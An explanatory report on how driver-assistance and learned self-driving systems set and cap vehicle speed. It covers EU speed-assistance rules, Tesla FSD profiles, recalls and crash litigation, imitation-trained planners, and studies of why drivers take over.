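Where the car does limit the speed, the RAC says that drivers can briefly override it by pressing hard on the accelerator, for instance to deal with a hazard ahead. They can also switch off the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on each time they start the car. Switching it off is easier in some brands than in others. Schwarzer writes in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* that a Tesla driver need only tap the speed limit symbol on the screen.

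The Commission describes speed assistance as a "best-effort" system and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the actual limit, even if the dashboard shows a different one. If the car has only an assumed limit, it must put a question mark beside the number. The mark helps drivers recognize an uncertain limit, but if the system misreads a sign with high confidence, the number looks the same as a correct one.

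### Accuracy and switching off

To win approval, a system must determine the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance on a test drive, and at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road. In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, argued that this measure hides the errors that matter most. It drove three cars, an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y, for just over 4,500 miles and also counted how often each one got the limit right at the points where it changed. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* gives the results for the best and worst cars:

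| | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best car | 98% | 90% |
| Worst car | 91% | 74% |

The two measures can differ this much because a car usually corrects itself at a later sign. On a 100-kilometre drive with 50 changes of limit, a car that got 13 of them wrong and took an average of 700 metres to correct each error would be right for 91 per cent of the distance but at only 74 per cent of the changes.

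Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reported that the MG displayed the wrong limit one time in four. That figure is fair for the moments when the limit changes, but not for the whole drive. These changes matter more for a car that adjusts its own speed, because that is when it brakes or accelerates. Euro NCAP says the MG combines map data with live camera images, so having both sources does not guarantee good results. The draft tests for 2026 count changes of limit, with a pass mark of 80 per cent, but passing that part earns only two points.

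Thatcham expects errors to reduce safety indirectly. Its statement in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International said that systems that misread limits frustrate drivers, "and they turn it off". In a survey by Which?, 46 per cent said they switched off speed assistance at least some of the time, more than for any other assistance feature. Most of them said they did so because they felt they did not need it, rather than for the reason Thatcham gave.

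A larger survey, of more than 13,500 members of European motoring clubs, found that many drivers considered speed assistance less reliable than adaptive cruise control and used it less often, according to FIA Region I, the federation of clubs that published the survey. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) found that 69 per cent used adaptive cruise control frequently or always and 12.8 per cent switched it off. One difference is that drivers turn on adaptive cruise control when they want it, whereas speed assistance turns on automatically when the car starts.

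Drivers support speed assistance more than these habits suggest. Brake, a British road safety charity, found in March 2025 that two-thirds of drivers wanted it to be mandatory, along with automatic emergency braking and drowsiness detection. In the United States, a 2025 survey described in IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* found that more than 60 per cent of drivers would accept audible and visual warnings, and about half would accept a car that slowed itself down.

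The systems reduce speeding when drivers leave them on. IIHS cites a Swedish trial from around 2000 in which several thousand drivers used different versions for more than a year, and every version reduced speeding violations.

### Tesla's offset and first profiles

Tesla combined several of these designs. Autopilot in a 2019 Model S capped the cruising speed at 45 mph away from highways. In October 2020, Tesla began giving a small group of owners FSD Beta, a test version of Full Self-Driving that also steered on city streets. The driver could set a speed offset, which the car applied to the limit it detected.

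Version 10.3 of Tesla's FSD, released in October 2021, added three profiles: Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla withdrew the version almost at once because of a fault with left turns at traffic lights, but restored the profiles a day later. Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, quotes the on-screen descriptions. Chill kept a larger distance from the car ahead and made fewer lane changes to gain speed. Average kept a medium distance and might roll slowly through stop signs without halting. Assertive followed more closely, changed lanes more often, stayed in passing lanes and might also roll through stop signs.

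None of these descriptions mentioned the car's speed, which the offset still controlled. In the five later profiles, the style determines the speed. But the early profiles already combined unrelated choices. A driver who picked Average for its following distance also accepted rolling stops, which are illegal. The names were also a poor guide to behaviour, since Nedelea found the differences between profiles hard to notice in normal driving.

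The rolling stops led to a recall in January 2022. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 vehicles and lists seven conditions that all had to hold before a car would enter an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. For example, the driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to detect no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Every road into the intersection had to have a limit of 30 mph or less, so the decision to stop depended partly on speed-limit data. Tesla knew of no collisions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that "there were no safety issues", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reported. Tesla still disabled the function with a software update.

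### The February 2023 recall

A year later, Tesla issued a recall partly because of how its cars adjusted their speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 vehicles and lists four situations in which FSD Beta might break traffic laws before the driver stepped in. Three involve yellow lights, stop signs and turn-only lanes. The other involves some variable speed zones, where the car adjusts its speed based on the signs it detects, the offset the driver has chosen, or both.

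According to NHTSA's summary, reproduced in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the system might "respond insufficiently to changes in posted speed limits" or fail to account adequately for a driver's decision to exceed them. The regulator was therefore objecting both to how the car handled signs and to how it carried out the driver's choice.

Tesla recalled the cars "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* lists three changes to speed control. The car would respond earlier to the speed signs it detected. A glow would appear behind the speed limit icon if the set speed was more than 50 per cent above the detected limit. Drivers could now set an offset only as a percentage, not as a fixed number of miles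 per hour.

Setting the offset as a percentage, rather than a fixed number of mph, reduces the excess speed where the limit is low. A fixed offset of 10 mph produces 75 mph in a 65 mph zone but 35 mph in a 25 mph zone, which is 40 per cent over the limit. An offset of 15 per cent produces almost the same speed in the 65 mph zone but only about 29 mph in the 25 mph zone. The driver gives up some control and has to do a little multiplication to predict the top speed.

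The glow is a much weaker safeguard. With a detected limit of 65 mph, it would appear only at a set speed above 97.5 mph. It also relies on the detected limit, so it cannot alert a driver when the car misreads a sign and detects too high a limit. The remedy narrowed the driver's choice of speed, but a driver could still set the car to exceed the limit.

### Braking with nothing ahead

Drivers also complained that Teslas slowed down for no visible reason, which many called phantom braking. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers reported rapid deceleration at highway speeds, without warning and often several times in one trip (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022).

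NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, after more than four years. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), its closing document, counts 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, nearly all of them from Tesla's own records. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is firm braking. The braking happened only with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD switched on, and it was separate from automatic emergency braking, which sounds an alarm.

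Misread signs can make a car slow unexpectedly, but NHTSA's evidence suggests other causes. Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

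NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. For predictability, the complaints are more serious than the crash record, because these drivers' cars slowed suddenly despite the set speed. The drivers typically responded by pressing the accelerator.

### Key Largo: pressing the accelerator past a cap

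A driver can exceed a speed cap by pressing the accelerator, but a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows that doing so can change more than the car's speed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) separates the facts Tesla and the plaintiffs accepted from those they disputed.

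Autopilot capped the speed at 45 mph on that road. McGee overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but Autopilot stayed on and kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, or more than a mile at 62 mph, the car displayed a visual alert that cruise control would not brake.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with another visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, while he was looking for the phone. The car ran through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing by it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

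When McGee pressed the accelerator, the car sped up and cruise control would no longer brake, but the steering stayed on. That makes it easy to lose mode awareness, because a car that still steers itself feels like one with Autopilot fully on. McGee testified that he thought his car would stop for a parked car. He also accepted that watching the road was his job and said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

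The parties disagreed about what the pedal had switched off, including whether it had disabled automatic emergency braking, and about how much Autopilot contributed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have accelerated and looked for his phone in a car without Autopilot. But Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, and the software still let him use it on Card Sound Road. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he often parked briefly to reset it.

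In August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the result (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in July that the jury had assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault. By then the case was before a federal appeals court, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia were asking the court to reverse the verdict or reduce the award.

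## Learned planners: speed becomes an output of the model, 2023 to 2026

When a car with conventional software adopts a misread speed limit, engineers can trace the mistake to a rule in the code, but a learned planner has no such rule. It is a neural network, trained largely on recorded driving, that outputs the car's path and speed directly. Tesla demonstrated one in August 2023 and released it widely in early 2024 as version 12 of FSD. *Tesla FSD vs Rivian Autonomy+ Ahead of Autonomy & AI Day* (Castillo, 2026) covers the series up to version 15. Version 13 still let the driver set a maximum speed, and Tesla removed that setting from the US version only in October 2025, more than a year after the learned planner's wide release.

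### Where the speed is

A modular system divides driving among separate programs. One finds vehicles, lanes and signs, another predicts how the vehicles will move, a third plans, and a fourth works the steering and pedals. The planner stores a target speed as a named variable and calculates it by a written rule, for example:

target speed = the lowest of the driver's maximum, the safe speed for the bend, and the speed that keeps the gap to the car ahead

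An engineer who wants to know why the car slowed to 70 km/h can check which of the three quantities was 70. One of the three is the driver's maximum, and the other two cannot raise the car's speed above it.

A learned planner usually outputs a trajectory, which is a list of points with a time attached to each. Suppose the network places the car 10.0, 20.2, 30.6 and 41.2 metres ahead at half-second intervals. The spacing grows from 10.0 to 10.6 metres, so the car will speed up from 72 to 76 km/h. The 76 km/h figure is implied by the spacing of the points and isn't written anywhere in the output or the software. The spacing depends on a huge number of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by an engineer.

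Tesla's network outputs even less. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, told a computer vision workshop in October 2025 that one large network takes in camera video, the route and the car's motion and produces "roughly two tokens", the next steering and the next acceleration (Elluswamy, 2025, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). The car's speed is the sum of many small accelerations. An output of 0.5 m/s² sustained for four seconds adds 7 km/h, although no single output looks like a decision to speed.

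Elluswamy argues that human preferences are too hard to write as code. A car nearing an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right compromise varies with the situation. In his other example, a driver with a clear view would cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, but a programmer would struggle to assign numerical penalties to driving through the puddle and entering the oncoming lane. These are good reasons to learn braking and steering from examples, but weaker reasons for dropping a maximum speed, which a driver can express as a single number.

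### How imitation teaches a network to speed

In imitation training, engineers give a network the camera images from one moment of a recorded drive, and the network outputs a trajectory or an action. A program calculates the error between this output and what the human driver did next, often as a squared difference, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. After millions of repetitions, the network's output for a scene resembles what drivers did in similar scenes.

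Suppose three recordings come from similar roads with a limit of 65 mph, where the drivers did 70, 72 and 74. A network that outputs 65 has squared errors of 25, 49 and 81, or 155 in total. If it outputs 72, the total is 8. Training to minimize squared error therefore moves the output away from the legal speed and toward 72. The network may well detect the speed limit sign, but it uses the sign only to predict how fast people drive.

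Speeding is so common that averaging over many drivers does not remove it. In the Boston study of adaptive cruise control, speeding was the norm in free-flowing traffic even when drivers controlled the pedals themselves. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of how well automated driving obeys signs, attributes the general problem to the training objective, which does not explicitly include traffic law.

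Averaging can also produce a speed nobody chose. If half the drivers do 60 and half do 80, 70 gives the smallest squared error. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, argue that speed is the ambiguous part of a trajectory, because the road constrains the path but leaves several reasonable speeds. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, BMW and TU Wien, ran two expert driving programs through the same simulated emergency, and the programs braked at markedly different points. One program, which had learned by trial and error, also varied its speed between three runs of the same route, with an average standard deviation of 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h.

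Recordings also omit some of the reasons a driver chose a speed. A camera does not capture that the driver was late for work, so a network may learn to associate the extra 8 mph with something visible, such as a wide verge. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists further shortcuts, including copying the expert's previous action. A car's speed usually changes little in half a second, so a network can score well in training by holding its current speed, but doing so on the road could prolong a mistake.

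### Changing the habit afterwards

Engineers can shift the speed by choosing different recordings. Leaving out the driver who did 74 lowers the average in the example from 72 to 71. Tesla selects its data heavily. Elluswamy describes reducing "500 years of driving" to the moments most useful for training, many of them rare, but does not mention whether the drivers were obeying the limit.

Another method adds a second training stage that rewards the network for good driving. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate expert driving in a simulator. They then had it try several slightly different actions in each scene. A program projected each action a short way ahead and checked it against three rules based on the UK Highway Code. The speed rule uses the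 lowest of the thresholds that the program derives from the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility.

The reward adds a score for following the rules and subtracts the squared distance from the expert's action. Suppose only the speed rule applies, and the expert broke it by using 0.6 of full throttle. Copying the expert exactly gives a reward of −1. Using the same steering with 0.5 of full throttle, which satisfies the rule, gives 1.05 − 0.01, or 1.04, so training favours the slower action even though it differs from the expert's.

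The best version raised the share of checks passed across all three rules from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent. The researchers scored separate actions on recorded simulator data instead of letting the network drive. Their work shows that rewards can counteract imitation, but about one check in 40 still failed. However, rewarding progress along the route will make the car faster unless another part of the reward limits its speed.

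Elluswamy says Tesla's simulator is useful for this kind of training, in which the car drives for a long time and the engineers verify that it hits nothing. Tesla has not disclosed what it rewards, whether it penalizes the network for exceeding the limit, or whether hand-written code checks the speed afterwards. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) lists "custom prompts" among the network's inputs without explaining them, so it is also unclear how a speed profile reaches the network. An outsider who sees an FSD car do 78 mph in a 65 zone therefore cannot tell whether the speed comes from imitating drivers, from the reward used in training or from a setting.

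### Feeding the driver's choice into the network

A designer can give the driver a say before the network plans, after it has planned, or when the software picks among several plans.

The first approach, called conditioning, gives the network a requested speed as an extra input. Shao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can Users Specify Driving Speed?* Recording drivers who follow speed requests exactly is expensive, so the researchers also tried relabelling ordinary driving. If the driver in a clip was doing 58 km/h a moment later, they labelled the clip with a request for 58 km/h. In simulation, training on relabelled clips worked about as well as training on expert demonstrations, and following a requested speed did not make ordinary driving worse. Commands to overtake were much harder to carry out because overtaking depends on how other vehicles behave.

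However, the relabelled recordings contain a "request" for 58 only where a driver found 58 reasonable. If an owner requests 58 in a narrow street where nobody in the data drove that fast, the network has no example of how to respond. The request is also just one of many inputs, and it strongly influences the speed but does not set a ceiling.

Designers can condition a network on a driving style instead of a speed. *StyleDrive* (2025) provides a benchmark for this, using labels such as aggressive, normal and conservative. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that such labels can reflect the traffic rather than the driver, since anyone stuck in a queue looks conservative, and proposes a continuous scale. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) adapts the network to recordings of the owner's own driving. Either approach might suit drivers better than a few fixed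 styles, but drivers could not tell from either one the maximum speed the car will drive.

### Clipping the output

Clipping limits the network's output without changing the network. Suppose the driver's maximum is 100 km/h and the network plans to overtake a lorry travelling at 90 km/h.

| Time (seconds) | Planned distance (metres) | Planned speed (km/h) | Distance with the cap (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
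| 1 | 28.5 | 103 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 106 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 110 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 120.0 | 113 | 111.1 |

After four seconds, the capped car is 9 metres short of the planned position, so the software has to adjust the steering too. If the plan was to begin moving left after two seconds, a car that keeps the original steering times will start 2.4 metres too early. In a tight turn, this error could put a wheel on the kerb. A better design keeps the path fixed on the road and changes only when the car reaches each point.

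Even with correct steering, the overtaking manoeuvre has changed. Suppose the car must gain 60 metres on the lorry to pass it and move back in. This takes about 9 seconds and 280 metres of road at 115 km/h, but about 22 seconds and 600 metres at 100 km/h. The network planned to pull out because drivers in its training data did so in similar traffic, and most of them could speed up to get past.

If the speed cap is not an input to the network, the network recalculates its plan from a situation it may seldom have met in training, such as being beside a lorry at a lower speed than planned, with faster traffic coming up behind. The car might complete the pass slowly, or it might drop back behind the lorry and pull out again. *TrafficSignBench* warns that filtering a network's output afterwards can introduce failures when conditions differ from the training data, and that those failures are harder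 to detect and correct.

The risk depends on how far the cap is below the planned speed. A gap of 5 km/h should matter little, since the recordings include plenty of slightly slower drivers, but a gap of 40 km/h could put the car in situations the network handles badly. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the network the maximum speed as an input and training it in simulation with the cap switched on. The cap still limits the car's speed, and the network can learn not to start a pass it cannot finish.

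### Choosing among several speeds

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues avoid asking the network for a single speed. Their planner learns the path by imitation, then scores a set of possible speeds along it. The scores cover collisions, red lights and stop signs. For a stop line, the training target depends on the braking the car would need:

a = v² / 2d

Here v is the speed and d is the distance to the line. With 40 metres left, a car at 50 km/h must brake at 2.4 m/s², which is comfortable, but a car at 80 km/h must brake at 6.2 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The software rejects any speed with a score below a threshold and picks the remaining speed closest to the driver's request. It repeats this at every step and brakes if no speed is acceptable.

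The team tested the method on 48 simulated routes from Shao and colleagues' benchmark. Adding it to TFv6, a strong existing model that accepts no speed request, raised the score for matching the requested speed from 69.64 to 82.53. The overall driving score fell from 92.59 to 88.47, and the success rate fell from 58 to 50 per cent. On two weaker models, both the speed match and the driving score improved. Letting the driver request a speed can therefore reduce driving quality, at least when the original model is already good.

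As published, the method does not let the driver set a true maximum speed. If the driver requests 50 km/h, the closest acceptable speed may be 52. The criteria also don't include the legal limit, so on a clear road the car could accept a request far above it. A designer could fix both problems by rejecting every speed above the driver's request or the detected limit before the method chooses one.

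### Tesla's version 13 and its rivals

A learned driving system can still let the driver set a maximum speed, and Tesla's own product is better evidence of this than any simulation. In version 13, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual page, the driver set a maximum offset as a percentage above the detected speed limit. The software calculated a maximum speed from the limit, the driving profile and other factors, such as surrounding traffic, and displayed it in blue. The driver could raise or lower this maximum with a scroll wheel, and could tilt the scroll wheel sideways to change the profile to Chill, Standard or Hurry.

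The maximum limited the car's speed but, as Tesla told owners, did not determine it. A driver who saw a maximum of 60 mph on the display could predict that the car would not exceed 60, but not whether it would do 52 or 59. Tesla also told drivers to "NEVER make assumptions and predict when and where" the car would stop at junctions.

Tesla also kept a driver-set offset in Europe, where its learned system needed exemptions from existing rules. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, drivers there can set an offset of up to 50 per cent, and the car cannot exceed 120 km/h on motorways.

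Other carmakers also let the driver enter a speed:

| System | What the driver sets | When the detected limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control | A tolerance above or below the limit | The set speed follows the limit |
| GM Super Cruise | A set speed | Updated versions adjust it and keep the driver's margin |
| Mercedes-Benz DISTRONIC | A set speed | The car can adopt the posted limit |
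| Rivian Universal Hands-Free | A set speed and a driving style | The set speed stays the same |
| Tesla FSD version 13 | An offset, a maximum and a profile | The software works out a new maximum |

Ford gives the example of a car that changes its set speed to 50 mph when it detects a 50 mph limit. On the F-150 pickup, the driver can add a tolerance, according to WheelsJoint's *How to enable Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control on Ford F-150*. Cadillac's *Start Driving Hands-Free with Super Cruise Driver Assistance Technology* explains that GM drivers press a button to set the speed before hands-free driving begins. In the updated version of Super Cruise that Carscoops tried, a car going 75 in a 70 mph zone would slow to 60 when the limit dropped to 55. Mercedes-Benz offers the adjustment to posted limits as a separate function.

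Rivian (2026) tells owners that they are responsible for changing the set speed. It also offers mild, medium and spicy driving styles, which the company says affect acceleration, braking and lane changes. A Rivian driver can therefore choose the spicy style and cap the speed at 60 mph, a combination that Tesla's later profiles do not allow.

Most of these systems do less than FSD, which weakens the comparison. Rivian's hands-free system does not follow a route or stop at traffic lights, so its set speed never has to account for a left turn across traffic. Closer rivals were only starting to appear in 2026. Potter reports in *Rivian Begins Invite-Only Rollout Of Its New Self-Driving Tech* that in October Rivian began inviting a limited number of owners to try a system that drives a whole route, with a wider release due in 2027.

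Mercedes-Benz already sells a system in China that drives from start to destination, developed with the Chinese software company Momenta. It developed the system for Germany and the United States, where sales are due to start in the first half of 2027, with the chipmaker Nvidia. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes the sensors and the turns the car can make but not how the driver sets the speed. The design combines programmed logic with AI, according to Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*, so a carmaker can use learned driving without giving up written rules.

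### One update, a whole fleet

By June 2026, Tesla had shipped its driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, according to Elluswamy. An update can replace the network in all of them. In a modular system, an engineer can rewrite the parking rule without changing the rule for motorway speed. A learned planner uses many of the same weights for parking and speed, so retraining it to park better may also change how fast it passes roadworks.

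Elluswamy calls this the "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one behaviour breaks another. His answer is to train a large enough network on all the difficult cases together and to test it thoroughly before release. A single release can still change several behaviours at once. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* lists changes to parking, responses to emergency vehicles and the handling of rare situations.

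Over-the-air updates improve safety when they fix a fault. In September 2025, Rivian recalled 24,214 vehicles because their hands-free software might not correctly identify the vehicle ahead, according to NHTSA (2025). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) shows that 24,107 of them, or 99.6 per cent, had the remedy by January. A faulty update could spread the same way, so it makes sense to start with a small group of cars, as Tesla did with its early test versions.

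Drivers may have little warning of what has changed. GM told owners of the 2026 Cadillac Lyriq about "improvements" to adaptive cruise control braking, without saying whether the car now brakes earlier, later or harder. A driver who has learned over several months that the car takes a certain bend at 70 km/h may find one morning that it takes the bend at 80.

Carmakers can test a new network before releasing it. Tesla replays old failures in its simulator. In one, the car had passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the newer network left more room. Engineers can also add a danger to a real scene, such as another vehicle cutting in. But the simulator is itself a neural network, trained on the same recordings as the driving network, and may be least accurate in the rare situations that matter most. Elluswamy describes evaluation as the hardest problem in self-driving, because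 a car can drive perfectly for a year and then make one serious mistake.

Testing can put an upper bound on the likely failure rate but cannot prove it is zero. Suppose a new network goes through 10,000 simulated school zones without speeding. Even if the simulation is accurate and the scenes are typical, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If 1.3 million cars each pass one school a day, that rate would mean up to 390 failures a day.

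Enforcing the driver's maximum speed outside the network offers a firmer guarantee. A few lines of code can cap the speed the network requests, and engineers can check that this code works whatever the network outputs. The guarantee is narrow, because the car still needs working brakes to stay under the maximum on a steep descent, and a speed below 110 km/h can still be much too fast in fog. But as long as a software update doesn't change that code, a car with its maximum set to 110 will not start choosing 115 after the update.

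## What driver studies show about control and surprise

A maximum speed that the software cannot exceed matters only if drivers object to the speeds a car chooses. Interviews, vehicle records and experiments suggest that they often do, usually because they prefer a different speed rather than because the car's choice is dangerous. Most of this research covers older or simpler systems than today's learned planners, and some of the best of it concerns steering, so it provides only partial evidence about speed.

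### Why drivers intervene

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, asked 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta whether and why they disengaged the system. They report that drivers disengage it when the car behaves oddly, seems about to fail or enters a road that looks too hard for it. The car also monitors the driver and ends assistance if it detects inattention or too high a speed. Passengers and other road users influence drivers too, who may switch the system off out of embarrassment or because a spouse refuses to ride with it on.

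Complaints about speed and braking conflicted. Some drivers disengaged to exceed the limit, pass a slower vehicle or close a gap. People in a hurry found FSD Beta too cautious and too law-abiding. Others thought it approached stopped traffic too fast, and one of them attributed 90 per cent of their own disengagements to braking.

Another driver braked early about 80 per cent of the time when traffic slowed, despite being "pretty sure it would stop". The car braked later than this driver would have, so they had to decide whether to brake before they could see what it would do. A third said of turning left through a gap in traffic, "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". These are failures of predictability, whether or not the car would have coped. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of the disengagements may have been unnecessary.

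FSD Beta users intervened over speed even though they could set a speed offset at the time, so having a speed setting does not stop people from intervening. The interviews can't establish how often they did so, because people report only what they remember and choose to mention. The respondents also came from online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent were men.

The best source on takeover frequencies is a study of a car with simpler driver assistance. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent Porsches to company employees for a week of commuting and had them record a voice note after every intervention. The usable data came from 17 drivers. The system was Level 1, so the drivers steered. It adopted the detected limit as its set speed, slowed for bends and followed the car ahead. Pressing a pedal or changing the set speed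 with a lever counted as an intervention.

The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes. The shares below give each driver equal weight:

| Reason for intervening | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Wanted a different speed at a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Wanted to speed up or slow down at a different point near a new limit | 10.3% |
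| Disliked the strength of acceleration or the following behaviour | 3.4% |
| Traffic situation the system could not handle | 27.7% |
| Car had misjudged which vehicle to follow | 7.0% |
| Car had the wrong speed limit | 5.3% |
| Unintended, unknown or other | 6.0% |

In half of all interventions, therefore, drivers changed a speed that the car had chosen as its designers intended. Wrong speed limits, which are tested heavily in Europe, accounted for about one in twenty. On straight roads, 85 per cent of the changes took the car above the limit, and only three of the 17 drivers used the lever to go below it. Drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied (rank correlation −0.60). Interventions in situations the system was not designed to handle were not significantly linked to satisfaction, perhaps because drivers did not expect help there.

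The drivers were a small group from one employer, and their car obeyed the speed limit by default. Drivers of a car that keeps up with faster traffic by default might well have the opposite complaint.

No comparable breakdown exists for recent versions of FSD. Tesla uses interventions as feedback and has required drivers to explain each one since May 2026, but the on-screen choices that Electrek lists are Preference, Discomfort, Navigation and Critical. A driver could report an unwanted speed under any of these except Navigation. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth analysed disengagements that volunteers had logged on a community website up to June 2026, and names lane errors and navigation as the two main categories of failure. Speed may still have bothered drivers, because they can change it without disengaging by pressing the accelerator or picking a calmer speed profile, and a count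 of disengagements can miss those corrections.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for unwanted speed in the car's motion. They collected video and vehicle signals from 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two-thirds involved carmakers' own systems, and the rest openpilot, an add-on system. Reviewers then excluded takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

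Their measure of urgency is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap:

looming = closing speed / gap

A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a looming (closing speed divided by gap) of 0.125 per second. If the closing speed stays the same for a second, the gap shrinks to 35 metres and looming rises to 0.143. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, and used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the second before the takeover. If the model driver would have reduced the closing speed to 4 m/s, looming would have been about 0.113, and the car's excess over the human response would be 0.03.

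Each extra 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20 per cent, so an excess of 0.03 raises them by about 70 per cent. In other words, people tend to take over when the car closes on traffic faster than a person would. The effect is real but small. Adding excess looming improved the prediction of takeovers from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The records don't include drivers' reasons for taking over, and this part of the analysis covers only cars with another vehicle ahead, so it cannot show how many drivers disliked doing 78 on an empty road.

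The same records show how long a correction takes to work. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance ended. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Drivers step in because the gap is shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until braking has slowed the car enough, so these figures don't mean that taking over created the danger. They do mean that a driver who relies on the brake to correct an unwanted speed has to start early.

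### Sharing the wheel when the automation fails

In the Delft simulator study, George and colleagues compared two ways for a driver and a car to share steering. Under haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver can feel how the automation is steering and resist it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The driver takes over fully by applying more than a small threshold force to the wheel, and the automation gradually resumes once the driver's force has stayed below that threshold for a second.

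Each of the 24 drivers completed eight automated runs, four in each mode, on a two-lane road where they had to overtake slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. In every run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might misdetect objects and that they had to intervene.

Under haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less peak force, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist and intervened more often. George and colleagues identified the driver's response by the onset of opposing forces in one mode and by the transfer of authority in the other, which may explain part of the difference in reaction times. The longer time to collision does not depend on these definitions, but that effect was much smaller.

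After each run, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. They scored haptic shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, and the ratings did not clearly differ. Telling drivers they were responsible was apparently enough to make them feel responsible, even when the design made the job harder.

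The drivers' written answers show most clearly how mismatched intentions hurt the ratings. Drivers felt misunderstood when the car moved back into its lane too early or when the wheel resisted them. They felt understood when the car's timing happened to match their own, even though it was following a prerecorded path and had not adapted to them. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by tuning the feel of the controls, without making the car respond any better to what they want.

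The ratings also give reason not to accept a driver's feeling of control as proof of actual control. George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but found the reverse. Perhaps a late, large correction feels more like control than an early, slight one. Of 15 links they had predicted between ratings and behaviour, only the one between opposing steering forces and feeling misunderstood held up, though with 24 drivers the study could easily have missed others.

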